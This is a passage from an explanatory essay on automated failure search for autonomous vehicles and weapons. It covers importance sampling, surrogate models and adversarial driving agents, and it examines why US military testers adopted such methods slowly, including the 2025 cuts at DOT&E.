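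In the landing with two faults, suppose the altimeter and the elevator each fail in one landing out of 1,000, independently, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail. The true crash rate is then one in a million. The tester makes each fault occur in half of the simulated landings, so both occur in a quarter of them. In 1,000 runs, about 250 crash, and each crash is given a weight of 0.000001 / 0.25, or 0.000004. Adding these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of about 5%. Plain random sampling would need more than 300 million runs for the same precision.

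The 1990s search could not produce such a figure, but an importance-sampling estimate can be badly wrong if the tester has overlooked a cause of failure. Suppose a certain gust also crashes the aircraft, and it occurs in one real landing out of 10,000 but in only one simulated landing out of a million. A thousand simulated landings will almost certainly miss it. The tester will still report one crash in a million landings, with the same small margin of error, when the true rate is about a hundred times higher.

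In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used a program to set the test probabilities. The program simulates a batch of drives, picks out the most dangerous ones, shifts the probabilities towards them and repeats. This cross-entropy method resembles selection in a genetic algorithm, except that the probability of generating any given drive is always known.

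The simulation had six cars on about two kilometres of a California motorway. One car ran the controller under test, and the others drove according to models trained on recordings of real traffic. A drive counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the tested car, fell below a threshold. Sampling with the learned probabilities produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as plain sampling, because the other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

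Precision improved less consistently. The table shows the results for a controller that used laser sensors instead of cameras, converted to dangerous drives per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain sampling, 1.3 million drives | Plain sampling, 100,000 drives | Learned sampling, 100,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
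| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the 0.14 threshold, learned sampling was about as precise as plain sampling that used two and a half times as many drives. At the 0.20 threshold, it was no better than plain sampling.

The last column also leaves out the drives used for learning, which took 100 batches of 5,000. If O'Kelly and colleagues had also used those 500,000 drives for plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 would have been about 5 per million, smaller than the 9 per million they got from learned sampling. Learning would make more sense for rarer events, or if the tester could reuse the learned probabilities.

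The method did better on a controller that used camera images. Learning took only 20,000 drives, and at the strictest threshold the standard error was 18 per million, against 46 for plain sampling with the same number of test drives, 50,000. The method therefore needed fewer drives than plain sampling for the same precision, even counting those used for learning. However, its estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds, by more than half in one case. The estimates would be too low if the method missed some kinds of dangerous drive, though chance may explain part of the difference.

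### Replacing some runs with predictions

When a run takes two hours, as on the Dawn test equipment, it can be worth using computing time to choose the next test carefully. Betts and Petty's drone tests and the first version of RAPT did this with a surrogate model, a quick approximation fitted to earlier runs.

Bayesian optimization, a common form of this search, chooses scenarios using both the surrogate's predictions and their uncertainty. Suppose the surrogate predicts that one scenario will leave two drones 30 metres apart, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and that another will leave them 40 metres apart, with a standard deviation of 20. One rule subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction, which gives 20 and 0 metres, and selects the scenario with the lower result. The tester therefore runs the second scenario, which is more likely to produce a very close approach and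 will also improve the surrogate where its predictions are less certain.

Adding a surrogate to a genetic algorithm means the search can learn from every run, including the harmless ones, where it would normally use only the scores of the scenarios in its population.

A wrong prediction can make the search overlook a real failure, but it doesn't create a false one, since the tester still runs the scenario in the simulator. The usual surrogates assume that similar scenarios have similar results, so they are least reliable around sudden changes, such as the radar blind speeds that worried the Navy testers. Requirements with "and" or "or" make this worse, because the score can change direction abruptly when a different part of the requirement starts to determine it. Fitting a separate model to each part partly avoids this problem.

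Corso and colleagues also note that Gaussian processes, the most common surrogates, scale poorly to many variables or many runs. One remedy in their survey uses a rough model of the whole space to pick promising regions, then fits a finer model within each. Surrogates are most useful when runs are slow and scenarios have few settings. If a simulated drive takes a fraction of a second, running it may take less computing time than using a surrogate.

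### A car that learns to cause crashes

A test program can also learn to act as an opponent. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a simulated car to make the car behind crash into it. The neural network driving the rear car was supposed to stay two seconds behind. The front car could only accelerate and brake, within limits that kept its driving plausible.

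These limits were a response to adaptive stress testing. Kuutti and colleagues complain that pedestrians were at fault in most of the collisions in an earlier study of that method. Testers can learn more about a car's driving when it crashes into the car in front.

The front car's reward was one divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so a two-second gap gave a reward of 0.5 and a 0.2-second gap gave 5. Kuutti and colleagues tested two controllers, one trained by imitating other driving and one by reinforcement learning. They tested each for 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes.

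| Controller | Collisions in earlier 10-hour test | Collisions with the trained front car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 0 | 11,227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 16 |

The earlier tests had used manoeuvres that people defined, with random speeds and timings, and their results suggested that the imitation controller was safer. Tests with the trained opponent showed that the imitation controller was less safe, because it kept accelerating to close a gap of more than two seconds even when the car in front was already braking hard.

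Kuutti and colleagues present this as a clear advantage over manual testing, but the manual test was much shorter. It lasted ten hours, equivalent to 120 five-minute episodes. Depending on the speed limits, the opponent needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, or 20 to 86 hours of driving, to cause its first collision with the imitation controller, so it would probably have found nothing in ten hours either. The experiment shows that a long guided search can find weaknesses that a short manual test misses, but not what 8,000 hours of random or hand-made manoeuvres would have found.

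The 11,227 collisions also include repeats of the same problems, because each training run tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, much as a genetic algorithm's population does. Separate runs found different ways.

Researchers still compare genetic algorithms directly with random selection. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Civil Engineering* (2025) describes work by Klück and colleagues on driver-assistance systems, in which a genetic algorithm was more likely than random selection to produce a critical scenario. The survey doesn't give the size of the difference.

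### Who credits the 1992 paper

Kuutti and colleagues trace the idea of learning to find failures in autonomous vehicles back to the 1992 paper by Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong. They describe its subject as controllers for aerial vehicles, a detail missing from its abstract.

The main survey of the field, by Corso and colleagues, doesn't mention NRL and cites nothing by Schultz. Its account of evolutionary algorithms begins with a 2003 paper by Zhao, Krogh and Hubbard on embedded control systems. Lee and colleagues don't cite the NRL work either.

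Software engineers knew about the 1990s method. Afzal, Torkar and Feldt (2008), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Non-Functional Search-Based Software Testing*, name two papers by Schultz and colleagues on testing the robustness of vehicle controllers, but exclude them because the study covers only 1996 to 2007. In *A systematic review of search-based testing for non-functional system properties* (2009), the same researchers explain that they chose 1996 because the first paper on using genetic algorithms to test how long programs take to run appeared that year.

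Researchers kept citing Grefenstette's other work for longer. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025), a framework for finding unusual and dangerous situations for self-driving cars, cites his paper on choosing the settings of a genetic algorithm.

### What has stayed the same

Like NRL's method, most of these methods treat the system under test as a black box, meaning they don't need access to its inner workings. Evolutionary algorithms also remain common. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested driving systems in detailed simulators, and at least eight of the papers used an evolutionary algorithm.

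People still design the scores, and their choices affect which failures the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. A car is longer than it is wide, so another car can get closer to its centre from the side than from the front or back. Sideswipes therefore got the lowest scores, and the search produced many of them. If the researchers had measured from the edge of the car, the search would probably have found a different mix of accidents.

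A search that finds no failure still proves little. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but usually only for a simplified model of the system.

A tester can at least measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possible scenarios. One measure in Corso and colleagues' survey uses the distance from each point on a grid of scenarios to the nearest test. Suppose the grid points are 10 units apart and the distances for four of them are 0, 2, 5 and 14. The formula caps each distance at 10, so the average is 4.25 and the coverage is 1 − 4.25/10, or 57.5%. This measure is practical when scenarios have only a few settings. With 20 settings and ten grid values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points, and no realistic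 number of tests will come near most of them.

All these figures also depend on the simulator. The two driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared often gave different results for the same scenario. For example, a tester might estimate from a simple simulator that a car will crash once in 100,000 drives, with an error of 10%. If that simulator misses half of the crashes that a more detailed one would show, the detailed simulator's figure would be two in 100,000. More runs in the simple simulator would reduce the 10% error but would not reveal the missing crashes.

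## Why weapons testing made little use of the method

Nobody seems to have published an explanation of why US weapons testers made so little use of NRL's fault search. The explanations below are inferences from how the military tested its weapons, and several may be true at once. One of the best records of weapons testing in the 1990s is the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), for which a panel reviewed test plans and simulations for new weapons. If Mullins is right that the 2017 trial at Keyport was the first in which a search helped to design field tests, that was 25 years after NRL's first paper.

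### Few weapons made their own decisions

NRL wanted to test controllers that run a vehicle without a person, but the military bought few such weapons in the 1990s. The panel's examples include the Longbow Apache attack helicopter, the M1A2 tank and the Javelin anti-tank missile, all of which need a crew or a gunner. To search for faults that defeat a weapon like these, a tester has to simulate the person too, as with the Pilot's Associate.

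Some weapons did act on their own for part of a mission, though. Two of the panel's other examples, the sensor-fuzed weapon and the BAT submunition, find vehicles with their own sensors after release. Problems could also combine in plenty of ordinary software. The National Research Council describes a Navy command system with about 40 components, in which upgrading any one component could cause trouble with the others. If each component has an old and a new version, there are about a trillion combinations, and a guided search would have been a reasonable way to choose which ones to test.

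The lack of suitable weapons explains the method's limited use in the 1990s well and plausibly in the following decade too, but it doesn't explain why testers didn't use the method on ordinary software. Testers' interest grew slowly even after unmanned vehicles spread in Iraq and Afghanistan. People still controlled most of those vehicles remotely, and commanders needed them so urgently that the ones with autonomous functions largely skipped the formal test process.

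### The law requires real trials

The US military tests a new weapon in two ways. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains that developmental testing compares the weapon with its specifications, while operational testing tries it in the field under realistic conditions to find out whether typical military users could fight with it. Since 1983 a Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen operational testing.

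By law, a major weapon can't go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until its initial operational testing is complete. An assessment "based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation", or on programme documents, does not count as this testing, and the exclusion for modelling and simulation remains in the current U.S. Code. A fault search run entirely in a simulator could therefore never have served as a weapon's operational test.

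The 1998 panel strongly supported this rule. Engineers usually build a simulator before anyone has used the weapon in realistic conditions, so the simulator tends to miss the failures that only appear in use. The panel's figures for the Javelin's launch unit show how large the difference can be:

| Test | Handling by troops | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability qualification test I | None | 63 |
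| Reliability qualification test II | None | 482 |
| Reliability development growth test | None | 189 |
| Preproduction qualification test | None | 89 |
| Dirty battlefield test | Limited | 78 |
| Force development test | Limited | 50 |
| Initial operational test | Typical | 32 |

A simulator built on the 482-hour figure would predict a failure about every 20 days of continuous use. In the operational test, the unit failed after a little over one day on average. Rough handling can't be the whole reason, because the first test gave only 63 hours without any troops, and the tests presumably differed in other ways. But a genetic algorithm can't find failures caused by soldiers' handling of the launch unit unless the simulator models that handling.

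Simulations could also overstate a new weapon's advantage. In one comparison by the Army's operational testers, a computer-only simulation showed the M1A2 tank to be better than the older M1A1. A simulation that tested a prototype with artificial inputs showed no improvement, and neither did the field test, partly because the new tank's software was immature.

Still, the law only limits the use of simulation as proof. Testers could use a simulator to choose field trials, and the panel urged them to do this more often. The National Research Council notes that developmental testing already included simulation. NRL's method fitted more naturally there because engineers could still change the controller. The law helps explain why operational testers didn't adopt the fault search as a test in its own right, but not why developers and test planners made so little use of it.

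### Testers had to report averages

A missile's requirements might specify that it hit its target 80% of the time. According to the National Research Council, testers often treated such a figure as an average over scenarios, weighted toward common or militarily important ones.

Suppose a missile is required to hit 80% of its targets on average. It hits 95% in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 80% of firings take place in clear weather and the rest in fog, its average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, so it meets the requirement. A search for the worst conditions would soon concentrate on fog. The designers would learn something important from that, but they couldn't tell from thousands of simulated firings in fog whether the missile meets the requirement.

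Adding the search's scenarios to the live test could even make the estimated hit rate less reliable. With 15 firings, 3 of them in fog, the testers would expect 12 hits, or 80%. If they moved five more firings into fog because a search had found a weakness there, they would expect a hit rate of only 55%, and the manufacturer could fairly object. They could correct for this by weighting the results, but only seven firings would be in clear weather, where the missile will mostly be used.

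Live tests had too few runs to spare many for this method. In an example from the National Research Council, a test officer has a budget for 15 scenarios. If a missile hits 12 targets in 15 firings, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 52% to 96%. A test manager with so little data has good reason to use every firing to estimate the average hit rate.

The panel wanted operational testing to focus more on finding serious design flaws, which suggests that checking requirements had taken priority. However, it also recommended choosing software tests mainly by how often people would use each feature. When money is tight, this finds the failures that users would meet most often, but it directs testers away from the rare combinations that a fault search is meant to find. The panel did allow special attention for critical features that are seldom used.

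The need to measure averages is a strong explanation for why live operational tests made little use of the method. It is a weaker explanation for simulated tests, because a search on a spare computer uses up no live firings. Testers also had other accepted aims. The National Research Council's list of possible aims for an operational test includes finding the most important flaws and measuring performance in the most demanding scenario.

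### Testers neglected other methods too

Some testers did want help choosing scenarios. Henry Dubin, the technical director of the Army's operational test command, asked the panel how to pick a very small number of scenarios that would show how a weapon performs in many others. The panel suggested statistical methods, which relied on assumptions better suited to estimating average performance than to finding hidden failures.

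In one of the panel's invented examples, testers fire a missile from four distances, with and without something obscuring the target. These are the miss distances:

| | 1 mile | 2 miles | 3 miles | 4 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| Obscured view | 15 | 23 | 32 | 40 |

The obscured view adds between 8 and 13 to the miss at every distance. If the testers assume that it always adds the same amount, each firing also helps them estimate the results of the others. If they also assume that the miss grows linearly with distance, in some cases they can get similar precision from roughly half as many firings.

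This trade-off is worthwhile when effects add up, but they don't in the landing with two faults. If the high-reading altimeter and the slow elevator each cause a performance loss of 0.05, the additive model predicts a loss of 0.10 when both occur, but the aircraft crashes, which is a loss of 1. A tester who relied on the model instead of running the combined case would miss the failure that NRL's method was designed to find.

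The panel also recommended combinatorial testing for software, which does cover combinations. With ten yes-or-no faults, six well-chosen runs can cover every pair in all four states: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. About half the faults would be active in a typical run, so finding the cause of a crash would still take follow-up runs. But a test manager could say in advance exactly which combinations the six runs would cover. That isn't possible with a genetic algorithm, so combinatorial testing may have been easier to defend in a test plan.

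Even these better-established methods were slow to come into use. The panel found defence testing well behind the best statistical practice, and a paper in a companion volume, the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), says that the statistical methods it describes for software testing were not in widespread use. Testers who hadn't yet adopted standard experimental design were unlikely to start with genetic algorithms. Part of the reason they made little use of NRL's method may therefore have nothing to do with the method itself.

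### Someone has to approve the simulator

Before the services could use a simulator to supplement an operational test, somebody had to accredit it, which means officially certifying that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accreditation comes after verification, which is checking whether the code does what its designers intended, and validation, which is checking how well the simulator matches the real world for that purpose.

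Validation could go wrong even when testers had field data. The Air Force checked a simulator of the sensor-fuzed weapon by firing the weapon at a tank and noting which parts it damaged. The simulator passed if it had given those parts a high probability of damage. Nobody checked the undamaged parts, so, as the panel pointed out, a simulator that predicted damage to every part would also have passed.

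A fault search needs even more from a simulator, which must correctly predict how a faulty vehicle behaves. Engineers usually have far more data on working aircraft than on aircraft with a weak rudder, a noisy sensor and a slow elevator at the same time. They also tended to check a simulator's responses by changing one input at a time, though a model could have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The panel warned that this method misses interactions between inputs, which a fault search depends on.

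The search can also concentrate a simulator's errors. Suppose that, out of 10,000 scenarios, a simulator correctly predicts all 10 that would crash the real aircraft but also predicts crashes in 100 that would not. It is wrong in only 1% of the scenarios, but 100 of its 110 predicted crashes are false. A genetic algorithm that looks for crashes will therefore collect mostly errors, and a test range with time for only a few live runs could use all of them on false predictions.

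The panel's own reasoning weakens the case that accreditation is a serious obstacle. It noted that a simulator needs to be only weakly predictive for some purposes, such as ranking scenarios by how hard they are on the weapon. Suppose a simulator predicts that two drones will pass 10, 20 and 40 metres apart in three scenarios, and the real distances are 25, 60 and 90. Every prediction is badly wrong, but the simulator still identifies the most dangerous scenario.

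The panel concluded that a simulator used to plan a test needs less thorough validation than one used to judge the weapon. Testers could have used a fault search to suggest live trials and then relied only on the live results. Accreditation probably did more to stop simulated failures from counting as evidence than to stop anyone from looking for them. No published case shows a test agency turning down a fault search because of the simulator it used.

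### Nobody carried it to the ranges

A test range needs more than a research paper to use the method. Someone has to connect the search to the range's simulators, train the staff, fix the software when it breaks and pay for this work year after year. Neither NRL's abstracts nor the Patuxent River paper describes a programme to do this.

Other promising methods stalled at the same stage. The panel was impressed by the Army test command's experiments with better ways to test software, but found that the command did not yet use them routinely. A laboratory outside the command would probably have found it even harder to get its methods adopted. In 2024 the Defense Science Board was still calling on the Pentagon to close gaps between research and the start of weapons programmes.

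The naval range tool RAPT, which had Defense Department funding and reached a range, is the best evidence that a sponsor matters. But RAPT also had faster computers and real autonomous vehicles to test, so its success doesn't show that a lack of money held the method back in 1993.

Weak evidence may also explain the lack of a sponsor. A programme manager with a shrinking budget would have wanted to see the method compared with manual testing before paying for it, and NRL's abstracts contain no such comparison. It isn't known whether NRL's researchers looked for a sponsor.

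### What the guidance says now

After unmanned vehicles became common, officials began to ask for new ways of testing them. In 2012, a Defense Science Board task force recommended that the Defense Department create developmental and operational test techniques for the particular problems of autonomy. A briefing by Autonomy COI (2015), a research group in the department, repeated the recommendation. The department also issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic testing, but these requirements are too general to guide testers in choosing scenarios.

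The operational test office gave more detailed instructions in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Test organizations must automate tests as far as possible. They must also combine live equipment with simulation so that they can safely explore how a system fails and how it performs when damaged. Any simulation that supplements live data must still be verified, validated and accredited.

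The manual gives three examples of advanced test methods:

- Combinatorial testing covers the interactions between inputs systematically.
- Fuzz testing feeds the software random and unexpected inputs.
- Differential testing gives the same task to similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault.

As the manual defines them, none of these uses the results of one test to choose the next. In practice, many popular fuzzing programs do, by making new inputs from old ones that reached new parts of the code. A tester could therefore follow the manual by using something quite close to a genetic algorithm, but the manual doesn't require one. It also doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a drone trained like the pursuers and evaders in the 2026 interception study.

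Guided search appears more clearly in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025. One section recommends automated searches for boundaries, which RAPT also searches for, and for outliers, which are results far from the usual pattern. For example, if two simulated drones pass 60 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 8 metres, a pass at 28 metres is four standard deviations below the average and worth a closer look.

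The guidebook recommends these searches for covering large numbers of possible tests and deciding where to test in the real world. It names RAPT and two other tools, BEAST and MARGInS. It also warns that the simulator must represent the system well enough, and that connecting it to the statistical tools costs extra. Testers in the 1990s would have faced much the same problems.

The section does not mention genetic algorithms. Another section, on failure path testing, recommends deliberately causing problems such as lost network connections and invalid inputs, and automating these tests where possible. NRL's method did both jobs at once by searching for combinations of faults to cause. A team could build the same method by combining the two sections, but it would have to see the connection itself.

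The guidebook is advice, so a programme can leave out automated search without breaking a rule. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), the department's manuals set requirements for testers, and its guidebooks explain how to meet them. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that don't act physically, so it wouldn't have covered the Pilot's Associate, the system the Navy testers most wanted to examine.

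Search therefore fits more clearly into the guidance for developmental testing than into the rules for operational testing. This is consistent with the explanations based on the law and on averages, which apply mainly to operational tests. Neither kind of test has a settled set of methods, however. The Department of Defense's page about its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging.

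### A smaller office for operational testing

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts at DOT&E. The Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. According to DefenseScoop, the order reduced the office's staff from 94 (82 civilian and 12 military) to 45 (30 civilian and 15 military).

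The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, followed what happened next. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorized civilian posts, including those without anyone in them:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
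| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some posts, but in January 2026 it had only half as many as before the order. The number of weapons programmes it oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, there were almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the cuts.

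The office's staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. The office's access to test data was also disrupted for about two months because a support contract was stopped. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts might get weapons into service faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

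The cuts can't explain what happened in the 1990s, and their effect on automated search is uncertain. The office oversees operational tests, but the services' own test agencies plan and run them, so the cuts don't take a search tool away from any test range. A short-staffed office might welcome more automation, but someone would still have to judge whether the simulator is good enough and whether a strange failure is real. Those judgments take the kind of expertise that GAO found the office had lost.

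Research on new methods may also suffer. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to test AI and autonomous systems, lists five sponsors, all from DOT&E. DOT&E is under orders to drop work that the law doesn't require, and it could easily decide to stop sponsoring such studies. The guidebook that recommends automated search came from a different office, the one for developmental testing, four months after the order.

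### Perhaps they did use it

Weapons testers may have used the method more than the published record suggests. A company that searched for faults in its own missile would have had little reason to publish the results, and a military would keep secret any list of the conditions that defeat its weapons.

Testers may also have used other names for this kind of search. RAPT's developers describe it as adaptive sampling, so someone who reads only papers about genetic algorithms will miss it. An engineer who writes a small program to find bad scenarios may call it a stress test. The 2025 guidebook shows that the Defense Department now accepts the general idea under the heading of outlier and boundary search.

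This view is plausible for scattered use of guided search inside companies and laboratories, but less so for regular use in weapons testing. The 1998 panel reviewed test plans and found that they made too little use of much more ordinary statistical methods, though it looked at only a few systems and simulations. Mullins, who worked at a laboratory with close ties to the Navy, described the 2017 trial as a first. Officials were also still asking for new techniques to test autonomy in 2012 and 2015, which would be odd if their own ranges already had a method that worked well.

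If the method was used in secret, these people might not have known. Old test plans and records of simulation runs could show whether it was, if the services and their contractors kept them.
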